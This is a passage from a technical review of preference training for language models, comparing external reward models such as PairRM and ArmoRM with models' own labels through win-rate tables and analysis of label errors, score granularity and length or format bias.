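To measure the labeller's effect on a score, an experiment has to keep the seed model, prompts and training algorithm fixed and change only how the answers are ranked. A few studies come close to this. Some replace one external reward model with another, which shows how much the choice of external labeller matters. Fewer compare an external reward model with the model's own grades, although this comparison is the one directly relevant to self-improving methods.

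### One external reward model for another

Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine algorithms on preference pairs that PairRM had selected. In July 2024 they added a second set of results, using pairs that ArmoRM had selected. The table gives the LC win rates in percent. The model scores 26.0% before this training.

| Algorithm | How the loss uses the labels | PairRM | ArmoRM | Change |
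|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | average log-probability per token, with a margin | 44.7 | 53.7 | +9.0 |
| R-DPO | DPO with an extra term against length | 41.1 | 48.0 | +6.9 |
| DPO | log-probabilities relative to a reference model | 40.3 | 48.2 | +7.9 |
| IPO | DPO's two log-ratios, with a fixed target for their difference | 35.6 | 46.8 | +11.2 |
| KTO | good and bad answers separately, without pairs | 33.1 | 34.1 | +1.0 |
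| RRHF | ranking loss on average log-probability, plus imitation | 31.3 | 37.9 | +6.6 |
| CPO | DPO without the reference model, plus imitation | 28.9 | 34.1 | +5.2 |
| ORPO | odds ratio between the two answers, plus imitation | 28.5 | 38.1 | +9.6 |
| SLiC-HF | ranking loss with a fixed margin, plus imitation | 26.9 | 33.9 | +7.0 |

"Imitation" means that the loss has an additional term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

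All nine algorithms scored higher with ArmoRM's labels. The mean gain was 7.2 points and the median was 7.0. The average improvement over the untrained model nearly doubled, from 8.5 to 15.6 points.

Chance in the evaluation can't account for most of the change. Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points for the win rates of the models trained on PairRM's labels. If the errors in two such scores were independent, the difference between the scores would have a standard deviation of about 2 points. A gain of 7 points is more than three times that, but KTO's one-point change could easily be noise.

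Raw win rates also rose, by 5.6 points on average, so the gain isn't a product of length control either. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter answers after the swap, and each of their LC win rates rose by more than the raw one. The other two, DPO and R-DPO, wrote longer answers, and their raw win rates rose by more than their LC win rates. All nine scores also rose on Arena-Hard, which uses the same judge, but only by 2.7 points on average.

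### Labels and algorithms compared

Switching from PairRM's labels to ArmoRM's raises DPO's score by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 9.0. Both gains are larger than SimPO's lead over DPO, which is 4.4 points with PairRM's labels and 5.5 with ArmoRM's. As a result, DPO trained on ArmoRM's labels scores 48.2%, higher than SimPO trained on PairRM's labels, at 44.7%. A reader who compared only those two scores, without checking the labels, would conclude that DPO is the better algorithm, although SimPO scores higher with either set of labels.

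Changing the labeller even reversed some comparisons between algorithms. KTO was 4.6 points ahead of ORPO with PairRM's labels but 4.0 points behind with ArmoRM's. A ranking of algorithms may therefore hold only for the reward model that labelled the training data.

Across the whole table, though, the algorithm affects the score more than the labeller does. The best and worst algorithms are 17.8 points apart with PairRM and 19.8 with ArmoRM. Much of that gap is between losses with an imitation term and losses without one. With PairRM's labels, SimPO, R-DPO, DPO and IPO average 40.4%, while the four algorithms with an imitation term average 28.9%. When Meng and colleagues added an imitation term to SimPO, using ArmoRM's labels, its LC win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

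They conclude that differences between algorithms shrink as the preference data improve. The raw win rates of DPO and SimPO fit this conclusion, as they were 2.6 points apart before the swap and equal afterwards, at 47.5%. But in LC win rates, both SimPO's lead and the overall range grew slightly.

### What else changed in the swap

The title question asks for a change in the labels only, and the SimPO runs don't quite meet that condition. Meng and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10 and $\gamma$ from 1.4 to 3 when they switched to ArmoRM. To see what this does, let $\Delta$ be the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's. The expression inside SimPO's loss is then

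$$\beta\,\Delta-\gamma=\beta\,\Big(\Delta-\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\Big).$$

The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is the lead that the preferred answer should have over the rejected one. It fell from 0.56 in the PairRM run to 0.30 in the ArmoRM run, so the preferred answer's tokens should be on average 1.75 times as probable as the rejected answer's in the first run, but only 1.35 times as probable in the second. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to departures from this target, and the loss was four times as sensitive in the ArmoRM run.

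The original search tried only 2.0 and 2.5 for $\beta$. Without a PairRM run at the new settings, we can't tell how much of SimPO's nine-point change came from the labels and how much from the settings.

The learning rate can also change the score a great deal. SimPO reached its 53.7% with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Meng and colleagues also tried $5\times10^{-7}$, which gave 44.6%, and $4\times10^{-7}$, which gave 38.8%. Halving the learning rate lowered the score by about as much as going back to PairRM's labels. SimPO's learning rate was the same with both labellers, so it doesn't explain the gain from changing labellers. But in a comparison where only one side's learning rate was tuned, the difference in tuning could create or hide a gap of this size.

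For DPO, the learning rate changed along with the labels. The best values in SimPO's public code, which later work adopted, are $7\times10^{-7}$ for PairRM's labels and $3\times10^{-7}$ for ArmoRM's. The swap is therefore best understood as comparing the top results the researchers found with each labeller. This is sensible for choosing a reward model, since different labels may need different settings, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the labels alone.

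### AlphaPO's repetition

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, repeated the swap on the same seed model, with newly sampled answers. They were mainly testing a new loss that changes the shape of SimPO's reward. Write $\bar p$ for the (geometric) average probability per token that the model gives to an answer. SimPO's reward is $\beta\log\bar p$, and AlphaPO replaces it with

$$r_\alpha=\beta\,\frac{1-\bar p^{\,-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

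As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's reward again. A positive $\alpha$ penalises low probabilities more heavily. Preference training often lowers the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one, and with a small positive $\alpha$ this happens less than in SimPO. Gupta and colleagues used $\alpha=0.25$ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The LC win rates, in percent, were:

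| Algorithm | PairRM | ArmoRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.2 | 47.2 | +8.0 |
| SimPO | 42.1 | 51.7 | +9.6 |
| AlphaPO | 45.4 | 53.0 | +7.6 |

The DPO and SimPO scores are 1.0 to 2.7 points lower than those of Meng and colleagues, but swapping the label source raises them by almost the same amount. DPO gains 8.0 points, compared with 7.9 in Meng and colleagues' results, and SimPO gains 9.6, compared with 9.0.

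AlphaPO's advantage over SimPO, by contrast, shrank from 3.3 points with PairRM to 1.4 with ArmoRM, which is within the noise. DPO with ArmoRM's labels also scored higher than AlphaPO with PairRM's. The PairRM version of AlphaPO reached 47.4%, about the same score as DPO with ArmoRM's labels, only after Gupta and colleagues trained it further with Wu and colleagues' SPPO method.

The repetition isn't fully independent because it uses the same prompts and reward models as the original, takes DPO's settings from SimPO's code, and changes SimPO's settings between the labellers in much the same way. Gupta and colleagues also say that researchers tune SimPO's settings to do well on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2, and they report scores from their own best runs. Neither study swaps the labels for a second seed model. Gupta and colleagues trained Mistral-7B only on PairRM's labels and Gemma 2 only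 on ArmoRM's.

### The model's own labels against ArmoRM's

Swapping PairRM for ArmoRM does not show how well a model's own labels would have done. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Their seed models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Qwen2.5-7B model to which they had given only basic instruction training.

Training had two stages. In the first, called distillation, both models learned to imitate a much stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V3. The teacher answered the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, at a cost of about 40 dollars, and the researchers fine-tuned each seed on those answers. In the second stage, each distilled model wrote five new answers to every prompt, and DPO trained it on the ones the labeller judged best and worst. The second-stage runs differed only in the labeller and in DPO's $\beta$, which the researchers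 tuned for each run.

Three of the labellers matter most for the comparison:

- The distilled model compared its own answers, two at a time, without help. Five answers make ten possible pairs, so labelling took 600,000 comparisons.
- The distilled model made the same comparisons, but with DeepSeek-V3's answer to the prompt in front of it. The instructions told it to check facts against this reference answer, to see how closely each answer matched it, and to mark down material that went beyond it.
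- ArmoRM scored the answers, without a reference.

Shi and colleagues also tried two automatic measures of similarity to the reference answer. ROUGE counts shared words and word pairs, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings. The LC win rates, in percent, were:

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 25.0 | 14.4 |
| DPO on ArmoRM's labels, without distillation | 49.2 | 32.6 |
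| Distillation only | 53.9 | 48.8 |
| Distillation, then DPO on ROUGE's labels | 56.4 | 50.9 |
| Distillation, then DPO on BERTScore's labels | 58.8 | 55.3 |
| Distillation, then DPO on the model's own labels | 67.5 | 65.1 |
| Distillation, then DPO on its own labels with references | 73.1 | 70.0 |
| Distillation, then DPO on ArmoRM's labels | 73.9 | 66.8 |

Labels from ArmoRM led to higher scores than labels from the unaided self-labeller on both models, by 6.4 points on Llama and 1.7 on Qwen. Shi and colleagues give margins of error of about ±0.7 points, but these cover only the evaluation, not how much a second training run would differ. Individual scores moved by up to 2.7 points in Gupta and colleagues' repetition, so the lead on Qwen is too small to rely on, while the lead on Llama probably isn't due to chance.

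Self-labelling still added 13.6 points to the distilled Llama and 16.3 to the distilled Qwen, so most of the benefit of the second stage didn't depend on an external reward model. ArmoRM and the Llama model are the same size, so size doesn't explain why Llama scored higher with ArmoRM's labels than with its own.

With reference answers, the self-labeller matched ArmoRM on Llama and beat it by 3.2 points on Qwen. The references come from DeepSeek-V3, so the model still had outside help, and Shi and colleagues call the setting "semi-self-improvement". The result shows that outside information can enter the labels without anyone training a reward model on preference data. But the references were less useful without a capable model to read them. Labels based on ROUGE similarity to the same DeepSeek-V3 answers added only 2.5 points on Llama and 2.1 on Qwen.

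References helped most on coding and mathematics questions, where a labeller can check an answer against a correct one. On creative tasks, they still helped Llama considerably but Qwen much less. Shi and colleagues suspect that a model needs more extensive post-training to use a reference well when many different answers would be good.

How well a model labels its own training data also depends on its prompt. Before the training experiments, Shi and colleagues measured how often various models agreed with human preferences on five test sets. Llama-3-8B agreed in 60.1% of cases with a basic prompt from earlier work and in 72.3% with the researchers' own prompt, which they later used for labelling without reference answers. Adding reference answers from GPT-4o raised agreement to 77.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the three figures were 73.5%, 74.5% and 77.4%. These results are only a rough guide to the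 labels used in training, because the tests used ordinary chat versions of the models and the distilled versions labelled the data. Even so, changing the prompt alone raised Llama's agreement by 12 points, so a comparison between an external reward model and a model's own labels depends partly on the prompt. ArmoRM's lead might have been larger with a weaker one.

One row of the table also helps confirm the earlier results. Training the undistilled Llama with DPO on ArmoRM's labels gave a score of 49.2%, within two points of what Meng and colleagues (48.2%) and Gupta and colleagues (47.2%) had reported for the same combination.

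### The teacher's share

Distillation from DeepSeek-V3 raised Llama's score from 25.0% to 53.9% before any labeller was involved, which is higher than the 49.2% from DPO on ArmoRM's labels alone. When Shi and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the teacher, distillation raised the score only to 28.7%.

The difference persisted through the second stage. LC win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent, were:

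| Stage | Teacher: DeepSeek-V3 | Teacher: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 53.9 | 28.7 |
| Then DPO on the model's own labels | 67.5 | 42.6 |
| Then DPO on its own labels with references | 73.1 | 44.4 |

Self-labelling without references added 13.6 points with DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher and 13.9 with GPT-4o-mini. The gain from references depended more on the teacher's quality: they added a further 5.6 points with DeepSeek-V3 but only 1.8 with GPT-4o-mini.

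Replacing the teacher therefore changed the score by 25 to 29 points, about four times as much as replacing Llama's own labels with ArmoRM's. A comparison of label sources that ignores the teacher can favour either source. The distilled model that labelled its own answers scored 67.5%, far above SimPO with ArmoRM's labels, which scored 53.7% in the original paper and 51.6% when Shi and colleagues measured it again. This gap is not evidence against ArmoRM as a labeller, since only the distilled model had learned from DeepSeek-V3's answers.

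The teacher's effect may be this large only on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, which Shi and colleagues ran with GPT-4o as the judge, the two distilled models scored similarly, at 42.2% and 40.7%. After training on labels made with references, they scored 58.7% and 58.3%.

### External reward models that did not win

Other reward models have done worse than ArmoRM. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used Starling-RM-34B, an external reward model more than four times the size of the model in training, to label answers. After one round, the LC win rate fell from 25.5% to 24.6%, but it reached 27.9% with Meta-Rewarding. The paper suggests that Starling's preference for long answers may be the cause.

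The experiment lasted only one round, and the difference of 3.2 points is less than twice what chance in the evaluation would typically produce. The first round of Meta-Rewarding also trains the model on its own gradings, so the source of the answer labels wasn't the only difference. Self-Rewarding with the length rule is the closer comparison because it leaves the gradings out. It reached 26.9% after one round, 2.3 points above the Starling run. Still, the result rules out the idea that a large external reward model will always beat a model's own labels.

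*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in self-labelling, which is that a model trained with DPO can rank its answers in two ways that often disagree. One is to prompt the model for a verdict, and the other is to compute $\beta\,h(y)$, the reward that DPO implies, from the model's probabilities. With ordinary Self-Rewarding on Mistral-7B, the two rankings disagreed on between 49.5% and 52.5% of newly generated pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

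Their method, SCIR, trains the two rankings to agree and uses a pair for DPO only when they do:

$$L=\mathbb{1}(\text{rankings agree})\cdot L_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{consistency}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if both rankings prefer the same answer and 0 otherwise. The consistency loss, weighted by $\alpha$, pulls each ranking's probabilities towards the other's only when the other is confident. The model updates its labels at every training step, whereas Self-Rewarding fixes them at the start of a round. SCIR also lowers the scores of long answers and averages the prompted verdicts over two prompts and both answer orders.

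Zhou and colleagues compared SCIR with two forms of Self-Rewarding and with training on labels from Skywork-Reward-8B, which they chose because it does very well on tests of reward models. They ran three rounds with 4,000 prompts each and report a 14% improvement in the LC win rate and better results than the baselines. Because that comparison covers the baselines as a group, it gives little indication of how large any advantage over an external labeller might be.

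The two runs also differ in more than the source of their labels. SCIR discards pairs on which its two rankings disagree, adds a second loss and corrects for length, while the Skywork run used ordinary DPO. Training on an external reward model's labels might benefit from similar filtering. SCIR is evidence that a carefully designed self-improving method can compete with a plain external-reward method, but it doesn't establish that the model's own labels are better.

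An external labeller usually combines outside preference data with a separate model trained on that data. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. In URPO, the model being trained writes answers and also learns to rank them from five public preference datasets, while the baselines use separate reward models trained on the same datasets.

URPO teaches ranking by reinforcement learning. The model sees a prompt with several answers and gives each a score $s_i$. Its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, which compares these scores with the known ranking $g$:

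$$\tau=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big].$$

The reward is the average over all pairs of answers, counting +1 for each pair in the right order and −1 for each pair in the wrong order. Four answers make six pairs, so if the model gets five right and one wrong, its reward is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. For open-ended prompts without a known ranking, the model writes eight answers, scores them together, and uses the scores as their rewards. The same training run includes mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

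Starting from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge, outperforming a baseline that used a separate reward model. It was also the better labeller on RewardBench, where it scored 85.15 and the separate reward model scored 83.55. Lu and colleagues attribute the result to the model's answering and labelling skills improving together, while a separate reward model stays frozen.

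URPO raises doubt about whether a separate labeller is needed, but it doesn't show that a model can do without outside preferences, because it learns from the same ones as the methods it is compared with. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, since training the model to rank answers changes its weights and may directly improve the answers it writes. The judge was GPT-4o, so the 44.84 can't be compared with the Llama scores above.

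### How large and how reliable is the gap?

In the published results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO with ArmoRM's labels gained about 11 points more over its seed than Meta-Rewarding did. The gap was smaller in three experiments that held most other things fixed. ArmoRM's labels beat unaided self-labelling by 6.4 points on the distilled Llama, 1.7 on the distilled Qwen and half a point in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Part of the 11 points therefore probably comes from differences in the loss, prompts and tuning, although none of the three experiments used exactly the seed model and procedure behind the published results.

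The choice among external reward models makes at least as large a difference. Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM raised scores by an average of 7 to 8 points in two studies, and labels from Starling-RM-34B led to lower scores than the model's own labels. Some of these changes are more alike than the percentages suggest, because a one-point change near the middle of the scale is a smaller change in log-odds, which the length-controlled regression uses, than one near the ends. Switching from self-labelling to ArmoRM raised the distilled Llama's score by 0.31 in log-odds, and switching from PairRM to ArmoRM raised the DPO score by 0.32 in Meng and colleagues' results. The starting models differ, so this is only suggestive, but it would mean that the distilled Llama was about as useful a labeller for itself as PairRM was for the original Llama.

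ArmoRM's advantage over PairRM, on one seed model, has held up best. ArmoRM also beat unaided self-labelling in all three direct comparisons, but only its lead on Llama is clearly larger than the differences between repeated runs. These experiments don't support a fixed advantage of any size for external reward models in general.

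## Why does a better external reward model raise the win rate?

Each of the nine algorithms that Meng and colleagues tried produced a higher score with ArmoRM's labels than with PairRM's. ArmoRM could be the better labeller in several ways. It may make fewer mistakes, score answers more finely, or add knowledge that the trained model lacks. It may also just prefer the same lengths and layouts as the judge. Any of these would raise the win rate, and a simple calculation shows why we can't distinguish them using the win rate alone.

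### A small model of labelling

Suppose each answer to a prompt has two hidden scores, one from the labeller and one from the judge. Across the answers a model might write, both scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of $r$. Real scores may not fit these assumptions, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

If we draw two answers at random, the labeller and the judge prefer the same one with probability

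$$P(\text{agree})=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}.$$

When the labeller picks the best of five answers, its pick scores on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean on the labeller's own scale, because the expected value of the highest of five draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.163. The expected gain on the judge's scale is $1.163\,r$ standard deviations, where $r$ is the correlation between the labeller's and the judge's scores.

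A labeller that agrees with the judge on 60% of random pairs has an $r$ of about 0.31 and gains 0.36 standard deviations. A labeller with 75% agreement has an $r$ of about 0.71 and gains 0.82, more than twice as much. Agreement is higher on the preference pairs than on random pairs, because the best and worst of five answers usually lie far apart. On the preference pairs, the judge would agree with the first labeller about 70% of the time and with the second about 92%.

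The gain depends only on how well the labeller agrees with the judge, whether or not people agree with either of them. Suppose the judge's score is $0.8q+0.6s$, where $q$ is the quality of an answer and $s$ its style, and the two are independent. A labeller that scores only style then has an $r$ of 0.6. It agrees with the judge on about 70% of pairs and gains 0.70 on the judge's scale, but the quality of the chosen answers stays average. A labeller that measured quality perfectly would gain 0.93. Judged by win rates alone, the style-only labeller would look like a somewhat weaker measure of quality.

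After selection, DPO trains on thousands of pairs, so a labeller's random mistakes tend to cancel out across prompts, while a consistent preference, such as one for bullet points, adds up. Two labellers with the same $r$ can therefore train quite different models.

### Fewer labelling errors

For self-improving methods, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* comes close to measuring this agreement directly. It compares the model's own grades with the judgments of gpt-4-1106-preview, the AlpacaEval 2 judge, using a prompt adapted from AlpacaEval.

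Both tests used answers written by the seed model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the first, GPT-4 compared two answers to each prompt in both orders, and the researchers kept the 170 pairs on which its verdicts were consistent. The model under test then graded the same answers. In the second, the model under test ranked seven answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared its top choice with its bottom choice. The table gives agreement in percent, with a tie counting as half.

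| Stage | GPT-4's pairs: Self-Rewarding | GPT-4's pairs: Meta-Rewarding | Model's best and worst: Self-Rewarding | Model's best and worst: Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 56.0 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on gradings | 51.5 | 51.5 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Round 1 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 55.2 | 60.1 |
| Round 2 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 54.9 | 61.6 |
| Round 3 | 55.7 | 58.6 | 61.1 | 63.4 |
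| Round 4 | 53.0 | 57.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

On GPT-4's pairs, the self-labeller did barely better than chance. With 170 pairs the standard error is almost 4 points, so the changes from round to round could all be noise. Agreement on the model's own best and worst answers was higher by the end, as the small mathematical model would predict. An agreement of 57.4% on random pairs implies an $r$ of about 0.23, and a labeller with that $r$ should agree with the judge on about two thirds of pairs made from the best and worst of seven answers.

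These figures make it less likely that labelling errors explain everything. Meta-Rewarding raised the LC win rate by 16.5 points, even though its labels agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance on ordinary pairs. The two methods also did equally well on best-and-worst pairs, although Meta-Rewarding's final win rate was four points higher. However, the tests used only the seed model's answers, while in later rounds the labeller had to rank answers from a changed model.

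The clearest evidence that reward model errors matter comes from an experiment that introduced them on purpose. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test of reward models and trained 120 of their own, some of them on data with reversed preferences. The worst of these picked the right answer out of four only 6% of the time. Reinforcement learning with its scores lowered a chat model's average over nine tasks from 54.1 to 38.0, whereas training with good reward models raised it to about 60.

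### Finer scores

A model that grades its own answers on a five-point scale often gives two answers the same grade. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes this as a weakness of its set-up and reports that separating the answers took careful averaging over many gradings. Grades also drifted towards the top of the scale, which left even less room to tell answers apart. After training on gradings, the model began to give grades of 4.5, 4.75 or 4.9, although it had been instructed to use whole numbers, and these fractions restored some of the lost distinctions.

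That paper reports agreement both with and without ties, so we can work out how common ties were. The seed model gave both answers the same average grade in about 8% of GPT-4's pairs. For Meta-Rewarding, the share was 23% after the second round and 22% after the fourth. Self-Rewarding, which never trained on its own gradings, ended at about 5% but had a lower win rate than Meta-Rewarding. Ties between random answers may do little harm when the method uses only the best and worst of seven.

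Other models have the same trouble with longer scales. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate four candidate answers from 1 to 10, the models tended to give several of them the same rating.

A finer score doesn't require a separate reward model. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked the model whether an answer was suitable and used the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. This labelling method is unrelated to the IPO loss that Meng and colleagues tested. On RewardBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct picked the better answer in 69.1% of cases this way and in 31.9% with the five-point scale. The second figure is below chance, presumably because ties counted as failures. The prompts also differed, and Garg and colleagues selected theirs for good performance, so the finer scale doesn't account for the whole difference.

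They also trained models with DPO on 4,000 prompts. Mistral-7B-Instruct started with a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 68.0% and reached 69.6% with five-point labels, 78.2% with labels from "Yes" probabilities, and 77.4% with labels from a Skywork reward model. The difference between the last two is too small to be meaningful with 500 test questions. A 1B Llama model, however, reached 7.2% with the reward model's labels and 2.8% with the "Yes" probabilities. Finer scores seem to have removed the disadvantage of self-labelling for the larger model but not for the smaller one, based on a single run of each.

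DPO uses only the order of two answers, so a finer scoring scale helps it only by breaking ties and correcting wrong orders. Coarse grades also can't explain ArmoRM's 6.4-point lead over self-labelling on Shi and colleagues' distilled Llama, because the self-labeller there compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them on a scale.

### Knowledge from outside preferences

A reward model can pass on knowledge from the people or models that labelled its training data. If the labels consistently favoured answers with correct dates, the reward model may learn to recognise such answers and rank them higher when it is used to train another model.

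What a reward model judges well depends heavily on the source of its preference data. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8B model on two collections: the Tulu mix, with 270,000 comparisons decided by GPT-4o, and Skywork's, with 80,000 comparisons from existing datasets. The best version trained on the Tulu mix scored 74.3% on factual accuracy, compared with 62.9% for the best one trained on Skywork's data. But the Skywork version was better at spotting answers that miss the question, scoring 93.7% compared with 71.3% for the Tulu version.

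Some of a reward model's knowledge comes from the language model it was trained from. In mathematics, a reward model trained from a 7B Qwen model scored 71.6%, slightly better than one trained from a 70B Llama model. But ArmoRM and the Llama model trained on its labels both descend from Llama-3 8B, so knowledge from the base model is unlikely to explain the advantage of ArmoRM's labels over that model's own.

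*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) held the underlying model fixed. It trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with several labellers, each of which wrote an analysis of two answers before choosing one. One labeller was Qwen3-8B itself, and another was a copy trained on outside preferences, many of them human. A third, also a copy, was rewarded in training only if it also gave the right reasons, with Gemini 3 Pro supplying the reference reasons. WildBench and Arena-Hard v2 use a language model as judge, while the AIME mathematics problems have answers that a program can check.

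| Labeller | WildBench | Arena-Hard v2 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.8 | 26.5 | 77.6 | 67.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B itself | 79.4 | 46.6 | 77.7 | 64.8 | 58.1 |
| Copy trained on outside preferences | 84.3 | 53.1 | 73.7 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| Copy trained on preferences and reasons | 89.2 | 59.5 | 75.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 |

Compared with self-labelling, outside preferences raised the two judged scores by 4.9 and 6.5 points but lowered both mathematics scores. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, if the labeller had passed on general knowledge, the average of all eight tests should not have fallen by half a point. The reasons from Gemini 3 Pro recovered most of the loss in mathematics and raised the judged scores further, which is better evidence that a stronger model can pass knowledge to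 the trained model through labels.

### Shared taste in length and format

The remaining explanation is that the external labeller and the judge favour the same surface features. A shared preference for length can't explain the gain from replacing PairRM with ArmoRM, since seven of Meng and colleagues' nine models wrote shorter answers after the swap. Length can also work against an external labeller, as it may have done for Starling-RM-34B.

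With other reward models, length matters more. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used several labellers to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. Their own reward model, STEP-GRM, writes a list of criteria, compares the answers on each one and then chooses between them. RubricRM also uses written criteria. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates (%) and the labellers' accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a test that penalises reward models for being swayed by style.

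| Labeller | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 67.7 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Skywork reward model | – | – | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| RubricRM | 82.7 | 70.0 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| STEP-GRM, 4B | 85.3 | 74.0 | 46.2 | 41.2 |
| STEP-GRM, 8B | 87.2 | 75.7 | 47.7 | 42.1 |

Chen and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion, drawn from the LC win rates, that the improvement reflects quality and not length. The 8B STEP-GRM raised the raw win rate by 14.2 points and the LC win rate by 5.9, so more than half of the raw gain disappeared under length control. More than half also disappeared for every other labeller in the table.

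The LC win rate doesn't correct for format, which can affect the labels. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. One answer offers comfort and practical advice, while the other lectures about anxiety. The labeller correctly prefers the first answer, but only because it has bullet points. Among HelpSteer3 comparisons that the labellers decided correctly, the specialised labeller RRM-32B gave reasons that did not match the reference in 59% of cases, compared with 40% for the general-purpose Qwen3-14B. A labeller that favours bullet points can look accurate on existing answers, but a model that trains on its verdicts can learn to add them.

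A reward model's preferences can also come from the model it was built on. Malik and colleagues used reward models to rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each family of reward models ranked answers from its own underlying model, or from close relatives, somewhat higher than the other families did. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data also favoured Tulu models' answers. Related preferences in the labeller and the judge are one way preference leakage can arise.

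### High benchmark scores and weak training results

If only a reward model's accuracy mattered, the one with the highest benchmark score would train the best chat model. RewardBench 2 tests this in two ways. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, and covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other skills.

The first use was best-of-N selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chat model before preference training, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests, including AlpacaEval 2. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each question. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected.

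For the second use, Malik and colleagues trained the same chat model with 17 of the reward models. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model keeps writing new answers and adjusts to their rewards. The results are averages over nine tasks, so they don't measure AlpacaEval 2 alone. Before this training, the chat model averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
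|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching training prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately poor (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, other training prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with a Llama Instruct base had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections, but PPO with them barely improved the chat model. This happened even though Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. The benchmark was useful for identifying bad reward models but not for ranking decent ones, since among the nine well-matched reward models, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference after PPO.

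The contrast probably arises because selection leaves the chat model unchanged. PPO moves the model towards whatever the reward model overrates, and the model can end up writing kinds of answers that the reward model was not trained to score. DPO on a model's own answers is in between, because the labeller ranks a fixed set of answers but training then changes the model. Part of ArmoRM's advantage in those experiments may come from a good match with the seed model, since ArmoRM and Llama-3-8B-Instruct both derive from Llama 3, while PairRM is older than Llama 3. The smaller gain from ArmoRM on Chen and colleagues' Qwen model is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

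Benchmarks also treat all mistakes as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that reinforcement learning does not. In their simplest setting, training raises the model's internal score for an answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the model's average reward. A wrong reward for an answer that the model almost never writes has little effect. Nor does it usually matter how far below average a bad answer's reward is.

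Some of a reward model's mistakes can even help training. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer 30% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with rewards of 0.8, 1 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The learning rate for each answer, its probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average, is then 0.37 for the mediocre answer and 0.014 for the excellent one. The model therefore first learns to give the mediocre answer, and may keep giving it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would avoid this detour, though a benchmark would count the low score as an error. Other mistakes have no effect. If DPO uses only the best and worst of five answers, for example, mistakes in the order of the middle three don't change the training data.

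Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They measured improvement with ArmoRM's scores in place of human preferences. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A version of accuracy that ignored harmless errors usually predicted improvement better, but still poorly. They found similar trends with a GPT model as judge.

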